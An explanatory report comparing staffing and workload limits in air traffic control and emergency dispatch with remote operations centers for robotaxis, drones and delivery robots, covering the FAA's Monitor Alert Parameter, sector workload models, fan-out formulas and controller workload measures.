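# Air traffic control and emergency dispatch staffing as models for robot operations centers

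## Three kinds of control room

In air traffic control centers, emergency call centers and robot operations centers, a small staff remotely serves a much larger number of aircraft, callers or machines. Aviation authorities and public safety agencies have had decades to work out how much one person can handle and how many people a room needs overnight or on a holiday weekend. Companies that run driverless taxis (robotaxis), driverless trucks, drones and delivery robots now face the same questions in their newer operations centers, where staff help when the machines cannot resolve a situation alone. How well the older answers apply depends on the work in each room, above all on whether people watch something continuously or wait for a call.

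### Controllers, call-takers and dispatchers

An en route controller handles aircraft between airports, working at a radar display. The controller is responsible, alone or in a small team, for a block of airspace called a sector. Several aircraft enter the sector in a typical ten minutes. For each one, the controller accepts a handoff from the neighboring sector, hears the pilot check in by radio, and compares the flight's path with those of the aircraft already there. US controllers usually have to keep aircraft five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft are projected to break that rule, the controller tells one pilot to turn, change altitude or change speed, then listens while the pilot reads the instruction back. Near the far boundary, the controller hands the flight off to the next sector and gives the pilot a new frequency. The controller keeps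 scanning between transmissions. An aircraft whose pilot has been silent for five minutes still takes up attention, because the controller has to know where it will be in another five.

Tower controllers look out of the window as much as at a screen, and they divide the work into positions, which are defined control-room jobs with their own duties. The local controller manages the runways, and in ten minutes may clear an arrival to land, watch it turn off, tell a departing aircraft to line up, check that the runway is empty, clear the takeoff, and start again. The ground controller directs traffic on the taxiways and asks the local controller before letting anything cross an active runway. En route rooms have positions too. At a busy sector, one controller talks to the pilots while a second coordinates with the neighboring sectors.

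In the United States, an emergency call goes to a public safety answering point (PSAP), commonly called a 911 center. The call-taker asks where the emergency is and what has happened, enters the incident into a computer, and often stays on the line to ask more questions or explain how to do chest compressions. In ten minutes, a call-taker may handle one cardiac arrest, six calls about the same crash, or no calls at all. The call-taker is free once a call ends, and the next call is usually unrelated.

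The dispatcher reads the call-taker's entry, often while the caller is still talking, chooses an ambulance, fire engine or patrol car, and sends it by radio. The dispatcher then logs when the crew sets off and arrives, relays what the caller has added, sends a second unit if needed, and checks on the crew if it goes quiet. A dispatcher therefore has ongoing responsibility for crews, much as a controller does for aircraft. In small centers, one person often does both the call-taking and the dispatching.

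### Remote operators

A remote operator is anyone who helps, monitors or drives a robot from a distance. In remote assistance, the operator gives advice or approval while the robot controls its own motion. In remote driving, the operator controls the motion directly. In remote monitoring, the operator follows the state of one vehicle or a fleet, usually through dashboards and one-way data feeds from vehicle to center. Koopman notes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the industry's safety consortium lists these as separate activities, alongside dispatching and customer support.

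The fullest public account of such centers is *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), from MITRE, an American non-profit research organization. It draws on visits to two automated-vehicle centers and on the experience of specialists who had worked in others. It sorts remote assistance into approvals, inputs and requests. In an approval, the vehicle proposes one or more options, such as a route around a double-parked car, and the person picks or confirms one. In an input, the person supplies the answer, by drawing the route or identifying an object in the road. In a request, the person initiates the exchange and tells the vehicle to do something different, such as change its destination or come to a minimal risk condition. This is the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot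 continue.

Most of what is known about this work from minute to minute comes from letters that seven companies sent in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that specialists at Aurora, a trucking company, respond when a truck signals for help, for example at an unusual road closure. Motional's reply gives a more detailed example, in which a robotaxi meets odd traffic controls in a pickup zone, stops, and sends the center a description of the scene with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past the blockage. The vehicle carries out the maneuver only if its own sensors show that it is safe.

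Agents at Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, do tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An exchange typically lasts seconds, so in ten minutes an agent may look briefly at unrelated vehicles, with gaps in between. By contrast, Waymo's Event Response Team does work close to an emergency dispatcher's. Its members deal with collisions, speak with police and riders, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

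Some companies let remote staff do more than advise the car. As a last resort, Tesla's operators may take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph from a fast lane onto the shoulder, though Waymo said in its letter to Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

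Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, thinks remote assistance is closer to driving than companies make out. A person who decides what color a traffic light is, or whether a shape in a crosswalk is a pedestrian, has made a driving decision without touching a steering wheel. He cites a case from January 2024 in which a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell. There were no reports of injuries. The companies reply that their software can reject bad advice, but it did not do so in that case. The case matters for staffing as well as blame, because agents who can cause such an event need enough time to look properly before they answer.

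### Assigned vehicles or a common queue

Rudin and colleagues describe two ways of dividing vehicles among remote assistants. Under assignment-based supervision, each operator has a fixed set of vehicles, stays aware of all of them, and handles all their requests. Under queue-based supervision, each request goes to the next free operator, who does not monitor any vehicle between requests and has to understand the scene quickly from the sensor feeds.

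An operator with assigned vehicles already knows something about the scene when trouble starts, but also has to monitor vehicles that need no help. An operator who takes requests from a shared queue has to learn the scene each time, but the queue keeps one operator from sitting idle while a colleague has more requests than one person can answer.

The older workplaces fit on the same axis, and where they fall on it decides what a workload limit can count:

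| Job | How work reaches the person | What a limit could count |
|---|---|---|
| En route controller | Assignment: every aircraft in the sector | Aircraft in the sector at one time |
| Tower controller | Assignment: the runways or the taxiways | Aircraft moving or waiting there |
| 911 call-taker | Queue | Seconds before an answer, calls per hour |
| Emergency dispatcher | Mixed: a standing group of crews, new incidents as they come | Crews and open incidents per dispatcher |
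| Remote assistant at Waymo or Tesla | Queue | Seconds before an answer, requests per hour |
| Remote driver | One vehicle for as long as the drive lasts | Vehicles per driver, which is one |

Mixed arrangements exist for robots too. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a small team with its own set of vehicles and a queue within that set. They also point out that requests, meaning instructions that a person initiates, tend to fall outside both schemes. The vehicle has not signaled for help, so somebody else in the building has to notice that it needs to stop or avoid a street.

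A center can therefore run a queue for help and still employ people who watch the fleet. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its remote guidance operation monitors its robotaxis, but that its staff are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. Tesla's operators, by contrast, watch the queue of help requests and cannot connect to a vehicle at will; internal software connects them when it assigns them a case.

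### Where the comparison comes from

Researchers drew the parallel well before robotaxis were common. *Super-Dispatchers* (Nneji, Cummings and colleagues, 2018), presented at a NASA workshop for flight dispatchers in March 2018, describes the remote operations centers that fleets of small on-demand passenger aircraft would need. It calls such a place a dispatch center, a call center or a supervisory control center. The center would also work with air traffic control on conflicts and separation. No single label fits because, as the paper's table of duties shows, the work depends on whether a pilot is on board. With a pilot, the center works like an airline dispatcher, planning flights within the controllers' restrictions and talking to the pilot when a route changes. Without one, its work is more like a controller's, since it monitors the status of the airspace, issues commands to aircraft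 and verifies their navigation on approach.

They left the number of vehicles per operator as an open question, but offered a way to study it with a discrete-event simulation, a model that plays out arriving tasks one by one on a clock. From the fleet size, degree of autonomy, team size and task arrival rate, the simulation calculates workload, delays, throughput and errors.

Missy Cummings, who led that work at Duke University, later applied the method to an emergency center. In *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations*, she lists air traffic control, flight dispatch and rail dispatch as existing kinds of remote operations center, then examines what would happen if a regional public safety dispatch center also took on tasks from highly automated vehicles. Her team simulated the center with one dispatcher and with two, in ordinary conditions and in emergencies. Even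 a small amount of vehicle work would probably overload a dispatcher working alone on an ordinary day. With two dispatchers, sharing all the tasks worked better than having one specialize in automated vehicles, partly because sharing kept both busy enough to stay attentive. This result favors a common queue over fixed assignment, but it comes from a model of one center, and Cummings warns that such models give only broad estimates.

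Rudin and colleagues applied the comparison to robotaxi operators in October 2025, listing air traffic control, aviation dispatch, remote medicine and security monitoring among the fields with similar centers. They also noted that a driverless car, unlike an aircraft, has no trained person on board. A controller speaks to a pilot who can see what is happening and take over from the autopilot, but a remote assistant depends on the car's sensors and software even to understand the problem.

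### Waymo's figures and its objection

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) made a narrower comparison in its 3 February letter to the companies, which compared remote assistance staff to aircraft dispatchers. Aircraft dispatchers are licensed, ground-based airline employees who share decisions about route, altitude and legal compliance with the captain. Their job is different from that of air traffic controllers or 911 dispatchers, although all three come up in the same discussions.

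Waymo answered on 17 February with the most specific staffing figure of any of the companies. It had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, and roughly half of the workforce was in the Philippines. Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) repeats the numbers and clarifies that the 70 include the Event Response Team.

Dividing the fleet by the number of agents gives about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio is not comparable to the number of aircraft in a controller's sector, because nobody at Waymo watches 43 cars. It also doesn't measure how many requests an agent handles, and it probably overstates the number of cars on the road per agent, since the fleet includes cars that are parked or charging. The figure is also dated. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a Semafor report that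 put the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October.

Waymo's other figures allow a slightly better estimate. Seventy people on duty around the clock make 11,760 agent-hours a week, and Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so the average trip has at most about 106 seconds of on-duty agent time behind it. The figures don't separate time agents spent on requests from time they spent waiting, and Waymo withheld the number of requests as confidential. All seven companies refused to state how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

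In the same letter, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of global operations and a former naval aviator, objected to the dispatch analogy, which he called simply wrong in the blog post. He wrote that aircraft dispatchers are responsible for monitoring a flight, routing it around weather and overseeing its mechanical state for the whole journey. Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. They answer a specific request from the driving software and return to a general pool, where the next request may come from any car.

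This describes the work well, and it rules out a cap on the number of vehicles per agent. A limit on the number of aircraft in a sector protects the controller's attention, because each aircraft takes some of it even when the pilot isn't speaking. An agent in a pool handles one vehicle during a request and none between requests. A cap of, say, 30 vehicles per agent would not protect anyone's attention, because no agent is trying to keep 30 vehicles in mind.

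The objection does not apply to the rules for call centers, and Waymo describes managing its agents much as a call center does. The company tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, matches each request with a free agent certified for that type, and measures agents on correctness and handling time. Emergency centers do much the same. The natural things to measure are therefore how long a car waits for an answer, what share of requests get one within a stated time, and how many agents the busiest hour needs. Waymo states only that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", and an average can hide a long wait for a few cars. The driving software also resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent has replied, much as some callers hang up before anyone answers, and a standard would have to specify whether those requests count.

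McNamara's argument also doesn't fully answer Markey's, because a person can accept that Waymo's agents watch nothing and still want them licensed. In his letter, the senator compared agents to aircraft dispatchers because both influence a vehicle's course from far away, and he stressed that dispatchers belong to a regulated profession.

The objection also assumes that the car can detect when it needs help. Koopman points to the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco that struck a pedestrian, misjudged the kind of crash, and began to pull over with the person trapped underneath. It had sent an alert to its operations center but did not wait for a response. An air traffic controller who sees an aircraft drifting toward another can radio the pilot without waiting for a call. In a purely queue-based center, no one is in a position to step in like this. If a company adds staff to watch for such cases,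 the limits on how much one person can watch apply to them after all.

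## How the traffic limit of an airspace sector is set

In the United States, each en route sector has a Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP), the aircraft count at which traffic managers receive an alert that the sector may be overloaded. The alert only starts a review, and controllers may legally work more aircraft than the MAP, so it is not a precedent for capping the number of robots per operator.

### From forecast to alert

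The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, uses a computer system to forecast the traffic in every sector. The system projects each flight from its filed flight plan or, if the airline hasn't filed one yet, from the flight's past behavior. It divides the coming hours into 15-minute blocks, finds the highest number of aircraft expected in the sector at any moment in each block, and compares that number with the MAP. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, describe the display as a row of boxes that are green when the forecast is well below the MAP, yellow when it gets close and red when it goes over.

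The alert goes to the traffic management unit, a group in each control center that plans traffic flows and doesn't talk to pilots. The FAA's current rule, *Monitor Alert Parameter*, requires the unit to look at least one hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours. The unit must analyze the period that triggered each alert. If the alert is red, it must then tell the staff responsible for the sector what impact to expect and what it recommends. If the alert is yellow, it must tell them only if something abnormal will make the sector less efficient. The unit logs each red alert with the sector's staffing at the time and keeps the log for 45 days.

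An earlier edition, the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter* (2014), says the two-hour view is for planning. It advises managers to act about one hour before the busy period, after checking the forecast again, and mainly when the count will stay at or above the MAP for more than about five minutes.

Managers often respond to a high traffic count with modest measures. According to Hanson and colleagues, they may accept the count for a short time, split the sector in two, or assign another controller to it. If that isn't enough, they can space aircraft further apart, reroute them, or delay flights on the ground. When the same sector sets off alerts at the same hour every day, the facility has to consider redrawing the sector or moving some of its traffic.

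A 17th aircraft can enter a sector with a MAP of 16 without anyone breaking a rule. The FAA calls the MAP a "trigger value" for periods when efficiency may suffer, and lets the unit change it during the day, for example when there are thunderstorms or a navigation aid fails. Traffic managers told Hanson and colleagues that in bad conditions staff often worked to a lower threshold without entering it in the system, so the alerts no longer matched the limit in use.

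An operations center could copy this procedure, but it would have less information to forecast from. The FAA knows from flight plans which aircraft will need a controller and roughly when. A robotaxi company may know its bookings an hour ahead, but it can only estimate from past trips how many of those cars will need help.

### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

From 1995 until early 2019, the FAA calculated the normal value of each MAP, called the baseline, only from the average time aircraft spent in the sector between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. over one working week.

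| Average minutes in sector | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

The table is based on the assumption that each aircraft takes 36 seconds of a controller's time. In the nine-minute column, an aircraft stays in the sector for 540 seconds, and 540 divided by 36 is 15. With 15 aircraft in the sector, one leaves and another enters every 36 seconds on average, so the controller finishes with one just as the next arrives. The same division gives 20 aircraft for twelve minutes, but the FAA capped the baseline at 18. Facilities could adjust the result by up to three either way, or by more if the traffic managers and the controllers' representatives agreed.

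In *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013) interpret this as a workload model with only one task, the handoff of aircraft into and out of the sector. Below the cap, the model allows every sector the same flow of 100 aircraft an hour. At the limit, the controller is busy every second.

The 36-second figure can't be right everywhere, because two streams of merging traffic need more attention per aircraft than a single stream of jets cruising at steady altitudes. Hanson and colleagues looked for this effect in five months of 2015 flight data from Miami's airspace. In one sector, the average flight lasted 15.5 minutes, which put the calculated MAP at the cap of 18, but the center had set it at 10. A few very long flights had pulled up the average; the median was 10.4 minutes. In another sector, flights averaged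 6.3 minutes and the formula gave about 11, but the center used 15. Flight times there varied little, which may have made the traffic easier to handle. Hanson and colleagues inferred these explanations from the data because they did not have the center's own reasons.

Even the average varied across seven ordinary weeks in the fall of 2015. The choice of week changed a sector's calculated MAP by 1.9 aircraft on average and by 4.6 in the worst case. A robot company that sets a ratio from one week of logs could have the same problem.

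Local staff had evidently corrected the formula by hand, so Hanson and colleagues advised the FAA to weigh the costs and benefits before paying for a new one. The FAA later replaced the formula with a workload-based method developed with MITRE, which it announced in *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), a notice that took effect that November. It removed the table from its manual in February 2019. According to the notice, the old formula did not account for a sector's workload and complexity or for changes in them over time, and it did not cover sectors that controllers regularly combine.

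The new method still produces an aircraft count for each sector. Neither the notice nor the current manual gives its equations or task times, so an outsider can't work through the calculation as one could with a row of the old table.

### Adding up the tasks

A published model of this general type comes from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the FAA and NASA. Welch, Andrews and colleagues, in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, multiply the time each task takes by how often it comes up, then add the results. The sum is utilization, the share of a person's available time taken up by tasks. They sort a controller's work into four types:

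- Background tasks, such as adjusting displays or reading the weather forecast, take the same time however many aircraft are present.
- Transition tasks come once per aircraft passing through: accepting the handoff, answering the first call, looking at the flight plan.
- Recurring tasks, mostly scanning and checking, come back at intervals for as long as an aircraft stays.
- Conflict tasks arise when two aircraft are on course to pass too close, and include finding the conflict, turning one aircraft away and putting it back on its route.

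Written out, with N for the number of aircraft, the model is:

Utilization = background + (transition time × N ÷ time in sector) + (recurring time × N ÷ interval between checks) + (conflict time × B × N(N + 1) ÷ sector volume)

B combines the separation distances with the average speed at which aircraft approach each other, and converts traffic density into a rate of conflicts. N appears twice in the conflict term because each of the N aircraft can conflict with any of the others. Doubling the number of aircraft from 8 to 16 raises the number of possible pairs from 28 to 120.

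The worked case is a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles that aircraft take 20 minutes to cross. Suppose there are 16 aircraft in it. Transition tasks take 15 seconds per aircraft, and 15 × 16 ÷ 1,200 seconds is 0.20. Recurring tasks take 2 seconds per aircraft every 300 seconds, which comes to 0.11. At this density a conflict arises about every 130 seconds and takes 50 seconds to deal with, adding 0.38. Background tasks are set at 0.10, and the total is 0.79. The same arithmetic for other counts gives:

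| Aircraft | Background | Transition | Recurring | Conflicts | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| 16 | 10% | 20% | 11% | 38% | 79% |
| 20 | 10% | 25% | 13% | 59% | 107% |

Welch and colleagues put the limit at the point where work fills 80% of the available time, because controllers in 1970s simulations reported that a sector was full at about that level. This sector's limit is therefore 16 aircraft. Four more, a 25% increase, would create more work than there is time for.

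The model also explains why the size and shape of a sector matter. When Welch and colleagues examined sectors in the northeastern United States, the most common alert thresholds were 15 and 16 aircraft in both small and large sectors. Sixteen aircraft in a sector of 1,000 cubic nautical miles would be packed ten times as densely as in the example, and conflicts would overwhelm the controller long before traffic reached the alert threshold.

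In clear weather, the highest traffic counts exceeded the model's limits in only ten of 455 sectors. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because most sectors never get enough traffic to fill up, and a model with limits set too high would also pass the test.

The task times are also a problem, because the researchers did not measure all of them directly and adjusted several until the model matched the peak counts. In *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, Welch (2015) fitted a revised version to 8,922 daily sector records from 2007, a very busy year. The estimated transition time fell from 15 seconds to 3.2 seconds. Recurring tasks became the largest part of the load near capacity, replacing conflicts, which had been the largest part in the 2007 paper's typical sector. With 17 aircraft at cruising altitude, recurring tasks took up about 48% of the team's time, compared with 6%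 for handoffs. Recurring work rose by 44% if every aircraft was climbing or descending substantially. Conflicts took the most time only in very small sectors working near their limit.

The total is more reliable than its parts, as Welch and colleagues warned in their earlier paper. Different sets of task times fitted the traffic almost equally well. Switching from one set to another changed average capacity by only 2%, but it lowered the estimated conflict work by 34% and raised the handoff work by 24%. A robot operations center can avoid that uncertainty because its software can record when each request begins and ends. It would still need another way to estimate the time operators spend just watching.

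The full model was also only a small improvement on the old rule. When Welch refitted the one-task MAP model to the same records, its limits averaged 6.8 aircraft above the observed peaks, compared with 5.9 for the full model. Much of each gap reflects low demand. The peaks were brief. In the New York center on one summer day, few counts above 13 lasted more than two minutes. A limit fitted to such peaks describes what an experienced team can handle in a short burst, and is too high a level to staff for all day.

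### Limits based on complexity

Another approach is to measure how complex the traffic is instead of counting aircraft. Researchers tried this with twelve experienced controllers in a simulation at the FAA's technical center near Atlantic City. They ran it in late 2006 and early 2007 and published the results in 2008. Each controller worked an invented sector, sometimes alone and sometimes with a partner. The traffic started at five aircraft and grew steadily, to as many as 50 after 50 minutes. Controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10 every two minutes and stopped the run when they felt they had reached their limit.

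The researchers then kept those of 52 complexity measures that helped to predict the ratings, including traffic density, variation in speed, and the number of aircraft near the sector boundary. The resulting formula explained 74% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 65% for a formula using the aircraft count. Both formulas also included staffing and the type of radio or data link. However, the researchers compared the formulas on the same runs that had produced them, and a formula with a dozen inputs will usually fit its own data better than one with three.

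The FAA's old table would have set the sector's MAP at 21, with the permitted adjustment of three. Controllers usually stopped with more than 21 aircraft on the screen, though a few stopped with fewer. The average complexity score when they stopped was between 5 and 9 on the same ten-point scale, but aircraft had already begun to come too close together at a score of 4. Below 4, there were no such errors, and controllers handled up to about 24 aircraft.

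So the controllers judged traffic to be manageable at levels where they were already making mistakes. Some of the errors may have come from unfamiliar displays and a made-up sector, and one sector is limited evidence. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with any ratio that a company gets by asking its remote operators how many robots they feel able to handle.

### Entries per hour in Europe

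European centers more often express a sector's limit as the number of aircraft that may enter in an hour. This fits the international definition of declared capacity, which counts aircraft entering an airspace in a given period. The draft text of the *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026), from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, lists entry rate and occupancy count as two ways to measure en route capacity. The MAP is an occupancy count, which is the number of aircraft present at once.

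Average occupancy is the entry rate multiplied by the time each aircraft stays. If 40 aircraft enter in an hour and each stays 12 minutes, the sector holds eight on average. But if 20 of the 40 enter within 15 minutes, occupancy rises to about 16. An hourly limit can miss this bunching, whereas an occupancy limit would catch it if the forecast was good enough.

Eurocontrol, which coordinates traffic flow across Europe, calculates sector capacity with a simulation method called CAPAN, described in Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*. The software simulates a sample of real traffic flying through the sector, usually over 24 hours. Each flight triggers a series of events, such as the first radio call, a search for conflicts, a descent clearance and the last call, and each event takes the controller a set amount of time. At least two working controllers from every unit in the study check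 the routes and task times. Analysts then plot the controller's workload against the number of entries per hour and fit a curve. The sector's capacity is the entry rate at which tasks take up 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes.

Russo reserves the remaining 18 minutes for recuperation and for work that doesn't come as separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. Eurocontrol's 70% is hard to compare with Lincoln Laboratory's 80%, because the Lincoln model counts scanning as a task and Eurocontrol leaves it out. A company that used either percentage for its remote operators would have to count the same tasks. If it logs only the time spent answering requests, being 80% busy could leave operators very little time for anything else.

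Eurocontrol has also considered limiting traffic by a live workload figure. In *Hourly Entry Count versus Occupancy Count Relationship*, it concluded from early results that the idea was immature and that regulating traffic on one workload indicator alone would be difficult. It then studied separate measures of complexity instead. Like the FAA, Eurocontrol uses workload to work out the limit, but gives it to operations room staff as a number of aircraft.

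### Fan-out, the robot version

Robotics researchers developed a similar calculation. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed estimating fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working acceptably, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

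Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

A robot that works alone for 504 seconds and then needs 36 seconds of help has a cycle of 540 seconds, so its fan-out is 540 ÷ 36 = 15 robots per operator. The nine-minute column of the FAA's old table gives the same number. Both calculations divide the length of a cycle by the attention needed in each cycle, and both assume that an operator at the limit has no free time. However, an aircraft leaves for good after its nine minutes, while the robot will need help again. If the operator should be busy no more than 80% of the time, the limit falls from 15 robots to 12.

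The formula also assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the one before. Real requests overlap, so Cummings added waiting time to the calculation. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, hasn't noticed that it needs help, or needs a moment to work out what is going on.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robot in the example waits 24 seconds on average, the result is 504 ÷ 60 + 1, or about nine robots instead of 15. The operator is working for only part of those 24 seconds, but the robot isn't doing its job during that time and may be standing in a traffic lane. The waiting time in turn depends on how many robots the operator has, so a center can't look it up in advance and has to get it from a simulation, queueing theory, or its own records.

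Both versions describe assignment-based supervision. Under queue-based supervision, the ratio still measures how much work each robot creates. In the example, 150 robots would keep ten operators busy every second if nobody ever waited, so the pool would need more than ten operators to keep waits short.

### Robots that get in each other's way

Fan-out has no conflict term. Fifteen robots make 15 times the work of one, because Olsen and Goodrich treated each robot as independent of the rest. Set against the sector model, this is what remains for robots:

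| Work in a sector | Operator with assigned robots | Operator serving a queue |
|---|---|---|
| Background tasks | Remain | Remain |
| Transition, once per aircraft | Taking over a robot, plus its requests for help | Requests for help only |
| Recurring checks | Remain | Disappear, since nobody watches between requests |
| Conflicts between aircraft | Remain if the operator has to keep the robots apart | Remain if the requests are about robots blocking one another |

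The conflict term greatly lowers the limit. In the Lincoln example the limit was 16 aircraft. Without conflicts, and with all else equal, it would be 36. Without the recurring checks as well, as in a queue, it would be 56. These figures are for an imaginary sector and don't measure how many robotaxis a person can help, but they show why a ratio from air traffic control will be too strict for vehicles that don't interact. In a related calculation, Welch found a limit of 28 aircraft for a very long, tube-shaped sector where all aircraft flew level and handoffs and conflicts were negligible. The recurring checks alone set that limit.

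Robotaxis spread over a city are close to the independent case, because each car's own software keeps it clear of other traffic, including the company's other cars. Delivery drones in shared airspace are not independent, at least while a person has to help separate them, so it also matters how they are divided among operators. If two operators each have eight drones in the same block of air, 64 of the 120 possible pairs include one drone from each operator. A cap of eight drones per person would allow this arrangement, in which each operator sees the other's drone as someone else's responsibility. Air traffic control avoids this by assigning a controller the airspace along with every aircraft in it, and handing aircraft over at the boundary.

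The same reasoning applies in a warehouse, where robots share narrow aisles. If routing software keeps them apart, operators have no conflicts to resolve on a normal day. When one robot stops in an aisle, the others may queue behind it and ask for help too, so the number of requests depends on how crowded the aisle is. An operator who is responsible for the whole aisle can clear the robot that is blocking the others. If the requests go to several people in a pool, each may see only one robot that cannot move, and nobody can see the cause until the software groups the requests.

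## How a controller's workload is measured during the shift

A capacity model gives the same workload figure for every controller in a sector, but controllers differ in how they cope with the same traffic. To measure one controller's workload, researchers ask for a rating every minute or two, hand out a questionnaire afterwards, time the controller's answers to questions about the traffic, or attach sensors. They do most of this in simulators, where distracting a controller is safe. Robotics researchers have since used several of these methods to study people who supervise drones and ground robots.

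### Four ways to ask

| Probe | Scale | When | What the controller does | What a late or missing answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) | 1 to 5 | Commonly every two minutes | Presses one of five buttons when a light comes on | No attention to spare |
| Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) | 1 to 10 | Every minute at first, every two minutes in some later work | Presses one of ten buttons | The same, though a blank has no agreed value |
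| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Six ratings, 0 to 100 | Once, after the run | Fills in a questionnaire | Nothing, since nobody times it |
| Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) | Seconds | Every few minutes, at times the researcher chooses | Accepts a question, then answers it with the radar display in view | Slow to accept: busy. Slow to answer: a poor grasp of the traffic |

Maior and colleagues say Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA) is the method industry uses most to monitor workload during a task. They class it as a secondary task, a small extra job that people neglect when the main one takes all their attention. According to *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, a reference page on the method, its labels originally ran from "low" to "overload". Eurocontrol's experimental center later changed them to run from "very low" to "very high", because many of its controllers were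 not native English speakers and the new labels used only four short words.

In an FAA simulation, twelve controllers rated their workload on a ten-button keypad as traffic steadily grew. A 1 or 2 meant the controller could do everything easily, and a 9 or 10 meant some tasks would probably go unfinished. If the controller didn't answer within 30 seconds, the keypad recorded a code for "no response". An analyst who leaves these missing ratings out of the average may be excluding the busiest moments.

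The NASA-TLX asks about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, the person also looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight:

Overall workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

In SPAM, the researcher signals that a question is waiting, for instance by calling on the line that controllers use to coordinate with other sectors. The controller takes the call when ready and is asked something like "Which of these two aircraft is higher?" The delay before taking the call is used to measure workload, and the delay between the question and the answer is used to measure situation awareness, meaning how well the controller understands the traffic. The controller may look at the display, and one who already knows where to look will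 answer sooner.

### How closely the answers follow the traffic

Stein (1985), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload*, introduced the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) and tested it with ten experienced en route controllers at the FAA's technical center. After at least four hours of training runs, each controller worked six one-hour simulations, two at each of three levels of difficulty. The levels averaged 4.8, 8.7 and 10.5 aircraft present, and the harder ones also had more conflicts and altitude changes. The controllers' workload ratings correlated with the level of difficulty at 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two other controllers sat beside them and also rated the workload, and their ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.86. These observers could see the radar display, so some of this agreement may only reflect how busy the display looked.

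Stein then tried to predict the ratings from the traffic. How tightly the aircraft were clustered, the number of outbound handoffs and the number of heading changes together had a multiple correlation of 0.85 with the ratings. They therefore account for 72% of the variation in ratings, which is the square of the correlation, rather than the figure of about 85% in his executive summary. The share would probably be lower on an ordinary shift, because Stein deliberately made the traffic vary widely.

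The link with performance was weaker. The observers' ratings of workload and of the controller's effectiveness had a correlation of −0.55, so one explains only about 30% of the variation in the other. A high workload rating is a reasonable sign of heavy traffic but a much poorer sign that the controller is about to make a mistake.

*An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996) compared ISA with other measures while people did a tracking task, in which error can be calculated directly. The ISA ratings correlated significantly with ratings made after the task, heart rate variability, and task performance. However, tracking a target is simpler than controlling traffic and has an obvious right answer at every moment.

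An experiment for the FAA compared SPAM with the NASA-TLX. Air traffic control instructors worked simulated traffic, and the researchers used the two measures to try to predict an expert's judgment of the instructors' work and the number of control actions left undone at the end. The workload score helped predict the expert's judgment. Counting undone actions is a useful idea for any control room, because people can keep their workload comfortable by leaving tasks for later.

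Researchers disagree about how much the prompts interfere with controllers' work. Stein asked his controllers how much the button presses had added to their workload, and their answers varied widely around the middle of the scale. Jordan concluded in 1994 that ISA was not intrusive. A Eurocontrol test the following year compared ISA with the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), which asks for three ratings at each prompt. The reference page *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)* reports that SWAT appeared to disturb controllers more, judging by their scores in the simulation, but it also mentions doubts about ISA under heavy stress. If those doubts are right, prompts disrupt controllers most under heavy stress, which is when researchers most want to measure workload.

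### Heart rate, voice and breathing

Sensors can measure workload without interrupting the controller. In one simulation, researchers recorded brain activity, blinks, eye movements, heart rate and breathing from eight US Air Force controllers. But these signals also respond to things other than workload. A controller's heart rate may go up because a supervisor is watching, even if the traffic hasn't changed.

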